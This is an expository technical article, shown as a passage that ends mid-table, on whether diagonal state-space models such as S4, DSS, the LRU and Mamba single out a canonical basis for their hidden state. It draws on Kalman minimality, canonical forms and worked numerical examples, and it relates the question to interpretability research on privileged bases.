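# Do diagonal state matrices give state-space models a canonical hidden-state basis?

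## State-space models, diagonal recurrences and the question of a basis

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural-network layer that processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a text, the samples of a sound recording, or the pixels of an image taken row by row. It stores information about earlier elements in its hidden state, a list of numbers whose length stays fixed however long the sequence gets. A transformer, the more common architecture for language, instead stores something for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), so its memory grows with the text. Control engineers have used the equations behind SSMs since about 1960 to describe physical systems that change over time.

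In most recent SSMs, each number in the hidden state decays at its own rate and never mixes with the others. Treating these numbers as natural units of memory, with one covering the last few words and another the last few hundred, makes sense only if the layer singles out those particular numbers. If a different set would have worked equally well, there is little point in asking what any one of them means.

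### The recurrence

At step k the layer receives an input u_k, updates its state x_k and produces an output y_k:

x_k = A x_(k−1) + B u_k

y_k = C x_k

If the state holds N numbers, the transition matrix A is an N × N table that determines what becomes of the old state. B holds the write weights, which set how strongly the new input enters each coordinate, and C holds the read weights, which set how much each coordinate contributes to the output. Starting from an empty state and substituting repeatedly gives

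y_k = CB u_k + CAB u_(k−1) + CA²B u_(k−2) + …

So an input from j steps ago reaches the output through the factor CA^jB. If A, B and C are the same at every step, the sequence of these factors, called the kernel, fully determines how the layer maps inputs to outputs. Two layers with the same kernel therefore give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if their hidden states differ.

Now let A be diagonal, with zeros everywhere except at λ_1, …, λ_N. The matrix equation splits into N separate ones:

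x_(i,k) = λ_i x_(i,k−1) + b_i u_k

Each coordinate is then a mode that is multiplied by its eigenvalue λ_i at each step. The kernel becomes a sum of N decaying terms, c_i b_i λ_i^j.

Take a mode with λ = 0.9 and write weight 1, and feed it an input of 1 followed by silence. It holds 1, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Its content halves about every 6.6 steps and falls to 1/e, or 37 percent, after 9.5. That second figure is the mode's time constant, −1/ln|λ|. Small changes of λ near 1 make a large difference:

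| Eigenvalue λ | Steps to halve | Time constant (steps) | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999.5 | 90% |

When inputs keep arriving, the mode at λ = 0.9 holds their weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the most recent input, 0.9 on the one before it, and so on. A steady input of 1 builds the mode up towards 10. The value of a single mode is not enough to tell a large earlier input from a smaller recent one, because an input of 1 seven steps back contributes about as much as an input of 0.48 at the present step. A second mode with a different decay rate would help separate the two cases, which is one reason a layer has many modes.

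An eigenvalue may also be complex, in which case the mode oscillates as it decays. Whether the eigenvalue is real or complex, its magnitude must be below 1 for the mode to decay. With complex numbers allowed, the diagonal form excludes very little in principle, because an arbitrarily small change to its entries can make any square matrix diagonalizable, a standard result that *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) relies on. In practice, diagonalizing a matrix can be numerically difficult, as the first of the modern SSMs showed.

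### From S4 to Mamba

That model was S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré built around a particular transition matrix, the HiPPO matrix, in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021). The matrix's formula comes from a theory of how to compress the history of a signal into a few numbers as the signal arrives. In a predecessor of S4, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on handwritten digits, presented pixel by pixel, from 60 to 98 percent. The HiPPO matrix is not diagonal, and although a change of coordinates makes it diagonal, the entries of that change grow to about 2^(4N/3) for a state of N numbers. For a state of 64 numbers this is around 10^25, far too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle accurately. S4 therefore uses a diagonal matrix plus a small correction.

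In *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022) dropped S4's low-rank correction and kept only the eigenvalues of the remaining matrix. Their model, DSS (diagonal state spaces), averaged 81.9 percent on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks with sequences of up to 16,000 steps, against 80.2 for S4 in their own runs. Random diagonal matrices did worse, so diagonal form alone does not explain the result.

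Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced S4D, a simplified successor to DSS, in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*. S4D computes its kernel with a much shorter calculation than DSS and keeps every mode from growing over time. The paper also explains that DSS can leave out the correction in S4 because, as the state gets larger, the kernel without the correction approaches the kernel of S4.

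These three models start from a continuous-time differential equation, x′ = Ax + Bu, and turn it into a recurrence by choosing a step size Δ. Under the usual conversion for diagonal models, a continuous rate a becomes the eigenvalue λ = e^(aΔ). Orvieto and colleagues instead built the LRU (linear recurrent unit) in discrete time. They started from an ordinary recurrent network, removed the nonlinear function from its state update, made the transition matrix diagonal and learned the size and angle of each eigenvalue directly. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) collects published results in which the LRU averages 86.3 percent on Long Range Arena, about the same as an improved S4 (86.1) and S4D (85.7).

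The models discussed so far apply the same parameters to every input. In *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the layer instead computes Δ, B and C from each token, while the continuous rates in A stay fixed after training. The layer can therefore store one token and almost entirely ignore another. Gu and Dao motivate this with a task in which a model must copy marked tokens from among irrelevant ones at unpredictable distances, which no fixed kernel can do well. SSMs with such input-dependent parameters are called selective.

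The models also differ in how they connect modes to channels. A layer receives a vector at each step, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, called channels. S4, DSS, S4D and Mamba give each channel its own bank of modes. In DSS, all channels share one list of continuous rates, but each has its own step size, so a mode with the same listed rate may fade quickly in one channel and slowly in another. Mamba learns separate rates for each channel. Its 2.8-billion-parameter version has 5,120 channels with 16 modes each, or 81,920 modes per layer. The LRU instead has one state shared by all channels, with write and read weights connecting every mode to every channel.

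The mathematical gap is smaller than it sounds. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) point out in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* that S4's separate banks amount to one large SSM with block-diagonal matrices. The gap still matters for interpreting a mode, because a mode in DSS summarizes the past of one channel, while a mode in the LRU summarizes the past of a learned mixture of all channels.

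Mamba does not quite fit this scheme. Amo Alonso and colleagues class it with the shared-state models, but Gu and Dao state that the SSM runs independently on each channel. The channels influence one another only through Δ, B and C, which the layer computes from the whole token.

### What makes a basis privileged

The hidden state is a point in an N-dimensional space, and a basis is a choice of axes along which to measure it. Suppose a layer has two modes, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Instead of the modes themselves one could record their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. With write and read weights adjusted to match, the outputs are exactly the same as before. The transition matrix is now

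[ 0.7  0.2 ]

[ 0.2  0.7 ]

and neither coordinate has a decay rate of its own, because each leaks into the other at every step.

The question of a basis matters to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal numbers of a trained network represent. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If any matrix O rotates the first layer's output and the second layer undoes the rotation, the function is unchanged, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁ = W₂W₁. If neuron 17 of such a network responds to, say, vertical edges, that is an accident, because an equally good copy of the network exists in which neuron 17 does something else. Only directions in the space as a whole, rather than single coordinates, could carry meaning.

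A basis is privileged when this freedom is missing, so that rotating the axes would change what the network can compute or how it trains. The architecture is often responsible, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating the inputs to such a function does not simply rotate its outputs. Brown and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to one layer's output before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy dropped markedly, and retraining did not make up for the loss.

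The training method can also privilege a basis. A transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, has no obvious preferred axes. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that its coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's update separately. A later LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation with evidence that language models trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam showed no such effect.

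A diagonal SSM privileges the modal basis, in which the transition matrix is diagonal, by construction, so the optimizer is not needed to explain why that basis is special. The layer has no parameters for the off-diagonal 0.2 in the example above, so it cannot represent the rotated version. This applies to the state inside the SSM layer but not to the residual stream between layers, which Mamba also has.

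### Three questions

Showing that a privileged basis is also meaningful requires answering three separate questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

Algebra determines which changes of coordinates preserve the diagonal form. Swapping two modes preserves it, as does doubling a mode's write weight while halving its read weight. Rotating two modes' coordinates by 45 degrees destroys it if their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, but not if both are 0.9. A basis counts as canonical here if the system determines it up to the order, scale and complex phase of its coordinates. In selective models, the transition matrix changes from token to token, so there must first be a single basis that diagonalizes all of its values. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which such a basis exists. DSS, S4D, the LRU and Mamba all meet them, though this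 does not make their diagonal bases unique.

Algebra can settle whether two trained networks that compute the same function share their modes if each is a single layer with a known kernel. It cannot do so for deep networks, whose layers might divide the work quite differently and still produce the same overall function. Even a privileged basis does not guarantee that the modes of deep networks will match. Brown and colleagues showed that the axes of their image classifiers matter, and also compared networks trained from different random starting points, matching up the neurons as well as possible. The match stayed far from perfect even in very wide networks, and in all but the narrowest it was worse than between two untrained networks.

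In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates across 12 language models, three of them Mambas, then repeated the comparison after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in every pair of models, which is evidence of slight convergence. The study compared residual streams, so it leaves open how the modes behave.

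Two networks could agree on every mode without any of the modes corresponding to a human concept. De Varda and colleagues also distinguish convergence from content, and they test content separately, on targets that include grammatical correctness, word categories and emotional tone. The original coordinates again did slightly better than randomly rotated ones and much worse than the best rotation the team could find.

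The word "meaningful" can be ambiguous. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) distinguishes axes that are merely unique and identifiable from axes that also align with the network's training objective. Researchers can learn from a mode's time constant how long it retains information, which is more than they can learn from most neurons. They can't learn from it what information the mode retains, because that depends on what the channel feeding it carries.

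S4 shows that a state-space model's hidden-state basis can be interpretable without being diagonal. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in the coordinates of the HiPPO matrix, each number in the state measures how much one smooth curve, a Legendre polynomial stretched over the past, contributes to the input's history. The matrix is not diagonal in these coordinates. Changing to the modal basis would give each number a single decay rate, but it would mix together the polynomial coefficients that made the original coordinates readable.

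## The same behaviour in many state coordinates

S4's Legendre and modal coordinates describe the same layer, as do infinitely many other sets of coordinates. In the early 1960s, control theorists worked out how much of a system's hidden state its inputs and outputs determine.

### Two layers with one kernel

Take a layer with two modes, whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. Both modes have write weight 1. Their read weights are 1 and −1, so the output is the first mode minus the second. In matrix terms, b = (1, 1), c = (1, −1), and the transition matrix is

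[ 0.9  0 ]

[ 0  0.5 ]

If this layer receives an input of 1 followed by zeros, its modes after j steps are 0.9^j and 0.5^j, so the output is 0, 0.4, 0.56, 0.604, 0.594 and so on. The output rises at first because the fast mode, which initially cancels the slow one, decays sooner.

Now take a second layer with b = (0, 1), c = (0.4, 0) and the transition matrix

[ 0  1 ]

[ −0.45  1.4 ]

The same input takes this model's state through (0, 1), (1, 1.4), (1.4, 1.51) and (1.51, 1.484). Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.4 gives 0, 0.4, 0.56 and 0.604, as before. Neither coordinate decays steadily from the start, and the second keeps rising for two steps after the input stops. But combining the coordinates recovers the two decaying modes. The second coordinate minus half the first begins 1, 0.9, 0.81, and the second minus 0.9 times the first begins 1, 0.5, 0.25.

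The two layers will agree at every later step as well, because they differ only by a state transformation. To see why such a transformation never affects the output, write the old state as x = Tz, where T is any invertible matrix and z is the state in new coordinates. Substituting this into the recurrence gives

z_k = T⁻¹AT z_(k−1) + T⁻¹B u_k

y_k = CT z_k

An input from j steps ago now reaches the output through the factor CT (T⁻¹AT)^j T⁻¹B. Adjacent T and T⁻¹ inside the power cancel, which leaves CT T⁻¹A^jT T⁻¹B. The remaining pairs also cancel, giving CA^jB, the same factor as before.

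Many different parameter settings give the same kernel. A layer with one input, one output and a dense 64 × 64 transition matrix has 4,224 parameters, 4,096 of them in the matrix, but its kernel depends on only 128 independent numbers, for example 64 eigenvalues and 64 residues (the products of write and read weights).

This freedom is a problem when researchers want to name the hidden coordinates. *State-space modeling of dynamic genetic networks* (2013) fits a linear state-space model to gene activity in T-cells, a type of immune cell, and treats the hidden coordinates as unmeasured proteins that regulate the genes. Without constraints, infinitely many versions of the model fit the data equally well. The paper therefore imposes several restrictions, including that the random noise in the state has equal variance in every coordinate and no correlations. That restriction alone would still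 allow any rotation of the axes, because rotating such noise does not change its statistics.

### Kalman's uniqueness theorem

Two layers can also share a kernel without being related by a change of coordinates. For example, we can add a third mode with read weight 0 to the first layer above. This mode stores the input but never affects the output, so the kernel stays the same whatever the mode's eigenvalue. No invertible matrix turns the three-mode layer into the two-mode one.

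Two conditions exclude such cases. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can take its state from zero to any value. It is observable if any two different starting states eventually produce different outputs under the same inputs. A system is minimal if no system with a smaller state has the same kernel. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that a system is minimal exactly when it is both controllable and observable, and that a state transformation connects any two minimal systems with the same kernel. Kalman worked in continuous time, but the same structural results hold in discrete time, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*.

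In the example, the kernel leaves no choice about the transformation. Right after the input of 1, the modal layer is in state (1, 1) and the other layer in state (0, 1), so T must send (0, 1) to (1, 1). One step later it must send (1, 1.4) to (0.9, 0.5). These two requirements determine all four entries of T:

[ −0.5  1 ]

[ −0.9  1 ]

With N coordinates, the first N steps give N such requirements. Controllability makes them independent, and observability makes the resulting T work at all later steps.

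A diagonal layer with one input, one output and no repeated eigenvalues is controllable if every write weight is nonzero and observable if every read weight is nonzero.

Systems that fail these tests occur in practice. Kalman describes a circuit whose inductor and capacitor are sized so that, starting from rest, it behaves at its terminals like a resistor. The magnetic flux and electric charge both depend on past voltage, but the voltage changes only their sum, and only their difference affects the current, so past voltage has no effect on the current. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on neglecting some modes.

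Kalman compared the theorem to E. F. Moore's result that the smallest finite automaton with a given behaviour is unique up to renaming its states. A linear system permits much more than renaming, since any invertible mixture of its coordinates gives the same behaviour. Kalman therefore regarded the state as an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly. Researchers can print a neural network's hidden state, but the numbers are just as arbitrary. For the second layer above, they might get 1.4 and 1.51, while for an equivalent layer given the same inputs the values would be 0.81 and 0.25.

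### What different canonical forms make simple

A canonical form is a rule for picking one representative from each family of equivalent systems. If two engineers apply the same rule to systems with the same minimal behaviour, they end up with the same matrices. There are several such rules, and each makes something different easy to see:

| Form | Transition matrix (rows) | Write weights | Read weights | What is easy to see |
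|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | How fast each coordinate decays |
| Companion | (0, 1), (−0.45, 1.4) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0) | How each output follows from earlier ones |
| Balanced | (0.940, 0.132), (−0.132, 0.460) | (0.733, 0.733) | (0.733, −0.733) | How much each coordinate matters to the output |

The second layer of the example is in companion form. Its bottom row contains the coefficients of a formula that predicts the output without mentioning the state:

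y_k = 1.4 y_(k−1) − 0.45 y_(k−2) + 0.4 u_(k−1)

Engineers can estimate these coefficients from recorded inputs and outputs without computing any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues appear only through their sum, 1.4, and their product, 0.45. Apart from a factor of 2.5, the first companion coordinate is the current output and the second is the next output.

In balanced form, each coordinate responds to the input as strongly as it affects the output, and the coordinates are uncorrelated when the input is white noise. Under the same noise, the two modes of the example have a correlation of 0.69, because the same recent inputs feed both. The first balanced coordinate is 1.05 times the slow mode minus 0.32 times the fast one. Its Hankel singular value, the usual measure of a coordinate's importance, is 4.72, compared with 0.79 for the other balanced coordinate.

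In *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024) move between these forms to shrink the state of a trained LRU. The layer starts in modal form. One of their methods converts it to balanced form, in which the transition matrix is no longer diagonal, and removes the least important coordinates. It then diagonalizes the reduced transition matrix, because the LRU stores only the diagonal entries of that matrix.

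The modal basis is one of several canonical choices. The balanced basis is at least as close to unique, since only the signs of its coordinates can change when no two are equally important. So uniqueness alone doesn't show that modes are the natural units of a layer's memory. Modes are the right coordinates for studying how long information lasts, but balanced coordinates are better for finding which parts of the state affect the output most.

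### When the modal form fails

Some systems have no modal form at all. The simplest case is a Jordan block, in which two coordinates have the same eigenvalue and one leaks into the other:

[ 0.9  1 ]

[ 0  0.9 ]

With b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 0), an input of 1 produces the outputs 0, 1, 1.8, 2.43 and so on, given by j × 0.9^(j−1). No finite sum of pure decays produces the factor j, so no diagonal layer of finite size has exactly this kernel.

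Gu and colleagues point out that the set of non-diagonalizable matrices has measure zero, so a matrix with randomly drawn entries is almost surely diagonalizable. They warn, however, that this does not account for how computers represent numbers.

Changing the Jordan block's bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.0001 separates its eigenvalues into 0.91 and 0.89. The matrix then has a modal form, with the kernel 50 × 0.91^j − 50 × 0.89^j. The first four values of this kernel are 0, 1, 1.8 and 2.4301, very close to those of the original. But each output is now a small difference between two large numbers, so rounding errors matter more. If the eigenvalues were 0.901 and 0.899 instead, the coefficients would be 500 and −500. It would also make little sense to ask what information either of these modes stores by itself, since the other cancels most of its contribution to the output.

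This can happen even when the eigenvalues are well separated. The HiPPO matrix has eigenvalues −1, −2, −3 and so on, but its eigenvectors are so nearly dependent that changing to modal coordinates requires the enormous numbers described earlier. When Gu and colleagues initialized S4D with a diagonal matrix that had these eigenvalues, accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than with a standard S4D initialization on images presented pixel by pixel, and about 10 points lower on recordings of spoken words. Two layers with the same eigenvalues are equivalent only if their write and read weights also match, and ordinary starting values for those weights are far from what the HiPPO matrix would require.

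Some researchers avoid eigenvector coordinates for this reason. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, studies recurrent networks with the Schur form. This form exists for every square matrix and uses only rotations and reflections of the axes, which never produce huge numbers. However, the resulting matrix is triangular instead of diagonal (with small 2 × 2 blocks for oscillating modes if all numbers stay real). For the companion matrix above, it has 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and a coupling of size 1.45 between them.

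In a network that Dräger trained to repeat a stored sequence, removing one group of such couplings left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing another reduced it to about 64 percent. However, the Schur form is not canonical for input-output behaviour, because the modal version of the example has the same kernel but no coupling.

### Canonical forms that jump

A useful rule for choosing coordinates should also be continuous, so that a small change to a layer leads to only a small change in its canonical form. Hazewinkel and Kalman showed in *On Invariants, Canonical Forms and Moduli for Linear, Constant, Finite Dimensional, Dynamical Systems* (1976) that a continuous canonical form exists for all controllable systems with one input, but not for those with two or more.

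With one input, the first N of the vectors B, AB, A²B and so on are always independent, so they can serve as the state axes. With two inputs, there are more than N candidate vectors, and a rule has to select N of them. Any fixed selection is not independent for some systems, so the rule must sometimes switch to another, and the coordinates may jump where it does.

Even a single real mode with two inputs has no canonical form that varies continuously with the system. Suppose its write weights are (cos θ, sin θ) and θ increases from 0 to 180 degrees. The weights go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which describes the same system with the sign of the state flipped, so the canonical form must end where it started. But if the form changes continuously and its weights never both vanish, it cannot switch sign relative to the original weights, so it ends at the opposite of where it started. A rule such as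 "make the first weight positive" avoids this contradiction only by jumping when the first weight passes through zero.

If the mode has only one output, scaling the state so that the read weight is 1 gives a continuous canonical form. Hazewinkel and Kalman found that a continuous form exists for minimal systems of any size with one output. They left open the case of several inputs and several outputs, and Hazewinkel returned to the question of continuous canonical forms in *Moduli and Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems, III*. For a single real mode, at least, no continuous form exists in that case, because the read weights can make the same half-turn as the write weights.

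An LRU layer has many inputs and outputs, while each channel in S4D has one of each. The obstruction is less serious for a modal basis than it may sound. In the example it concerns only the sign of the state, which the definition of a canonical basis used here leaves free. The directions of the modes change continuously as long as no two eigenvalues meet. Where they meet, continuity can fail. Hazewinkel and Kalman point out that the Jordan form, which extends the diagonal form to matrices that cannot be diagonalised, is not continuous either.

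### Why nonlinear networks have fixed units

Each unit in an ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its input, such as tanh, which squeezes large values towards 1 or −1. This nonlinearity removes nearly all of the freedom to change state coordinates. Albertini and Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) that if two such networks respond identically to every input, they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to the order of the units and, for functions like tanh, their signs. The result holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

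A linear unit with write weight b and read weight c turns an input u into cbu, so the weights b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1 give the same output, 2u. If the unit applies tanh to bu, the same two pairs give 2 tanh(u) and tanh(2u), which approach 2 and 1 as u grows. Albertini and Sontag's argument uses small inputs instead, for which tanh(bu) is approximately bu − b³u³/3. After multiplying by c, the coefficient of u gives cb and the coefficient of u³ gives cb³. Dividing the second by the first gives b², which leaves only the sign of b unknown.

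In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag extended the theorem to networks that update in steps, and counted the equivalent versions of each network. A network with n units has 2^n × n! versions, which is a finite number, though more than 10^18 for 16 units. The versions differ only in the order and signs of their units, so none of them mixes two units together.

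*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the same pattern in networks without recurrence. With a tanh between two linear layers, the only coordinate changes that preserve the network's output are reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs. A transformer's query and key vectors still allow any invertible change of coordinates, because they affect the result only through their product.

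### What the diagonal architecture adds

Orvieto and colleagues developed the LRU in steps that changed which coordinates were special. They started from a network in which tanh made the units the special coordinates. Removing tanh from the recurrence improved accuracy on all four Long Range Arena tasks for which they report the comparison. On ListOps, which consists of nested operations on lists of digits, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 50.4 percent. Removing tanh also made the coordinates arbitrary, because a dense linear recurrence works equally well in any basis. They then made the transition matrix diagonal, which made the coordinates special again, but these coordinates were the modes of the recurrence instead of the original units.

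A dense linear recurrence without repeated eigenvalues already has a modal basis, which anyone can compute from the trained weights. If the layer is minimal, its kernel determines the eigenvalues. The modal basis is therefore canonical in a dense linear layer too, although it is not privileged there. The diagonal architecture aligns this basis with the coordinate axes, so researchers can read off the decay rates directly and the optimizer adjusts each mode's parameters separately.

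## What stays free when all eigenvalues differ

A change of basis is allowed in a diagonal layer only if it keeps the transition matrix diagonal. When all the eigenvalues differ, very few changes of basis meet this condition.

### Only order and scale

Let Λ be a diagonal transition matrix with entries λ_1, …, λ_N, all different. Suppose a state transformation T turns it into another diagonal matrix M with entries μ_1, …, μ_N, so that T⁻¹ΛT = M. Multiplying both sides by T gives

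ΛT = TM

Consider the entry of T in row k and column i. On the left-hand side Λ multiplies it by λ_k, and on the right-hand side M multiplies it by μ_i, so

(λ_k − μ_i) T_ki = 0

Each column i of T is an eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue μ_i. Because the eigenvalues of Λ all differ, μ_i can equal at most one of its diagonal entries, and column i must be zero in every other row. T is invertible, so each column has exactly one nonzero entry, and no two columns have it in the same row. T can therefore reorder the modes and multiply each by a nonzero number, but it cannot mix them.

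By Kalman's theorem, a state transformation connects any two minimal layers with the same kernel. If both layers are diagonal with distinct eigenvalues, that transformation can only reorder and rescale the modes, so the modal basis is canonical up to order and scale. In a complex-valued layer, the scale factors can be complex, so each mode's phase is also free. If two eigenvalues are equal, a column of the transformation matrix can have two nonzero entries, and the argument fails.

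Counting parameters also shows that one scale per mode stays free. A diagonal layer with 64 modes, one input and one output has 192 parameters, 64 more than the 128 independent numbers in its kernel. In *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025) count 2N + 1 parameters for a system with N state coordinates, rather than 2N, because they include a direct connection from input to output.

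They also describe a practical problem with the order of the eigenvalues. They want to infer a probability distribution over possible systems from recorded data, but the same N eigenvalues can appear in N! orders. They therefore work with the coefficients of the companion form, which do not depend on the order. For the same reason, researchers comparing two trained networks have to match modes by their eigenvalues and weights, not by labels such as "mode 7".

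In a time-invariant layer, the scale of a mode must also stay constant over time, because the layer's weights are the same at every step. If the unit for measuring a mode shrank by a factor λ at every step, as the mode's content does, the recorded number would never decay. All the forgetting would come from growing write weights and shrinking read weights. Rochau shows that such time-varying coordinates can turn any layer with invertible transitions into one whose transition matrix is the identity.

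### Eigenvalues and residues

Dividing a mode's coordinate by s changes its write weight from b to b/s and its read weight from c to cs, but leaves their product, the residue cb, unchanged. The eigenvalues λ_i and residues r_i together determine the whole kernel, r_1 λ_1^j + … + r_N λ_N^j. If the eigenvalues are distinct and the residues are nonzero, the kernel also determines both.

The example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 had a kernel that began 0, 0.4, 0.56, 0.604. The companion form gives each later value as p times the previous one minus q times the one before that, which leads to two equations:

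0.56 = 0.4p

0.604 = 0.56p − 0.4q

The solution is p = 1.4 and q = 0.45. These are the sum and product of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. The first two kernel values then give r_1 + r_2 = 0 and 0.9r_1 + 0.5r_2 = 0.4, so the residues are r_1 = 1 and r_2 = −1. Both modes can therefore be recovered from four output values alone.

With several inputs and outputs, as in the LRU, each mode has a list of write weights and a list of read weights, and its residue is a matrix containing all their products. For write weights (3, 4) and read weights (2, 1), the residue is

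[ 6  8 ]

[ 3  4 ]

Write weights (3, 4) with read weights (2, 1) give the same matrix as write weights (6, 8) with read weights (1, 0.5). The overall size of each list is arbitrary, but its proportions are fixed, so this mode stores its two input channels in the ratio 3 to 4 in every equivalent version of the layer. The function thus determines both which mixture of channels a mode stores and how long the mode keeps it.

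### How DSS and the LRU set the scale

DSS trains only the product of the write and read weights. Gu and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to fixing every write weight at 1 and training the read weights, which removes the free scale. Each mode then holds a plain decaying sum of its inputs.

S4D can also train the write weights. This doesn't let the layer represent any more kernels, but Gu and colleagues found that it gave a small, consistent improvement. One possible reason is that redundant parameters change how training proceeds. Under plain gradient descent, a step on the read weight alone changes the residue in proportion to b², while steps on both weights change it in proportion to b² + c².

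The trained weights of different models are not directly comparable either. The strongest version of DSS divides the powers of each eigenvalue by their sum over the sequence. On long sequences this sum approaches 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99, so a trained weight of 1 corresponds to a residue of 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

The LRU multiplies the input to each mode by a normalization factor γ. Without γ, a mode with a write weight of 1 and white-noise input of variance 1 would settle at a variance of 1/(1 − |λ|²). Its typical size would be 2.3 for λ = 0.9 and 22 for λ = 0.999, so slow modes would hold much larger values. Orvieto and colleagues initialize γ to √(1 − |λ|²) to cancel this difference, which gives 0.44 for λ = 0.9 and 0.045 for λ = 0.999.

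The model stayed at chance level on Path-X, the hardest Long Range Arena task, when trained without the normalization. Adding it and using small initial angles for the eigenvalues raised accuracy to 94.2 percent.

However, γ does not fix the scale of a trained LRU. Because γ, the write weights and the read weights are all trainable, γ adds another redundant number per mode. Orvieto and colleagues also tried recomputing γ from λ at every training step, which worked about equally well but still left the write weights free. Researchers can fix the scale after training, for instance by rescaling each mode's write weights to a total length of 1 and adjusting its read weights to match.

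### Step size and continuous-time rate

Models that start from a differential equation have a further redundancy, because different pairs of rate a and step size Δ can give the same eigenvalue, λ = e^(aΔ). For example, a rate of −1 with a step size of 0.1 gives about 0.905, as does a rate of −0.1 with a step size of 1.

The step size also affects the write weight. The usual conversion turns a continuous-time write weight b into b(e^(aΔ) − 1)/a, which is 0.095b in the first case and 0.95b in the second. Making b ten times smaller in the second case removes the difference. If Δ is the same at every step, the kernel therefore determines the product aΔ but not a or Δ separately.

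A decay to 90.5 percent per step thus describes the layer's memory in a way that a trained rate of a = −1 alone does not. Expressing a time constant in seconds also requires the sampling rate of the data. In audio with 16,000 samples per second, a mode with λ = 0.999 has a time constant of about 62 milliseconds, whatever its values of a and Δ.

When channels share their rates, as in DSS, their step sizes can only be rescaled by a common factor, because multiplying one channel's step size by ten would require dividing every channel's rates by ten. The ratio between two channels' step sizes is therefore a real property of the layer.

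Orvieto and colleagues tested whether it is useful for Δ to control both decay and writing. They replaced Δ with a separate parameter for each role, kept the same starting values, and found no drop in performance.

### Size of a mode and size of its contribution

Suppose a mode has write weight 1 and read weight 2. An equivalent version has write weight 100 and read weight 0.02. Its content is a hundred times larger, but its contribution to the output, the content times the read weight, is the same at every step. Ranking modes by content size, or by write or read weight alone, is therefore arbitrary, but ranking them by contribution is not.

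The choice of scale for a mode does not affect how strongly its content correlates with a property of the text, or what happens when the mode is set to zero. It does affect distances between hidden states and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and can therefore just pick out the modes with the largest numbers.

The same problem arises outside SSMs. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) analyses a method that adjusts the hidden states of policies trained to imitate experts. The method multiplies each coordinate by a/(a + β), where a is the coordinate's variance and β sets the strength. With a = 1 and β = 1, it halves the coordinate. Doubling the coordinate first raises its variance to 4 and the factor to 0.8, although the model still represents the same distribution of hidden states. Changing β can compensate for rescaling only if every coordinate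 is rescaled by the same amount.

### Modes that the function does not determine

Modes that are never written or never read contribute nothing to the kernel. An unwritten mode stays at zero if the layer's state starts at zero, but an unread mode can still hold a detailed record of the input. A researcher might find that this record predicts some feature of the text very well, even though the network does not use it.

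Even a mode with a nonzero residue can be hidden in a particular dataset. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) considers systems whose full state is observed during a single run without input. When the eigenvalues are distinct, that run determines the transition matrix if and only if the initial state contains every mode.

An SSM layer's state starts at zero, so the input has to provide the variation needed to tell its modes apart. Under a constant input of 1, the output of the example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 settles at 10 − 2 = 8. Many other pairs of modes also settle at 8, so only their outputs before settling distinguish them.

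### Nearly equal eigenvalues

The kernel determines every mode that is written and read, provided that it is known exactly. With small errors, this can fail badly. Compare three layers:

| Eigenvalues | Residues | Kernel at j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 10 | j = 20 | j = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.91 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.7381 | 0.2732 | 0.1014 |
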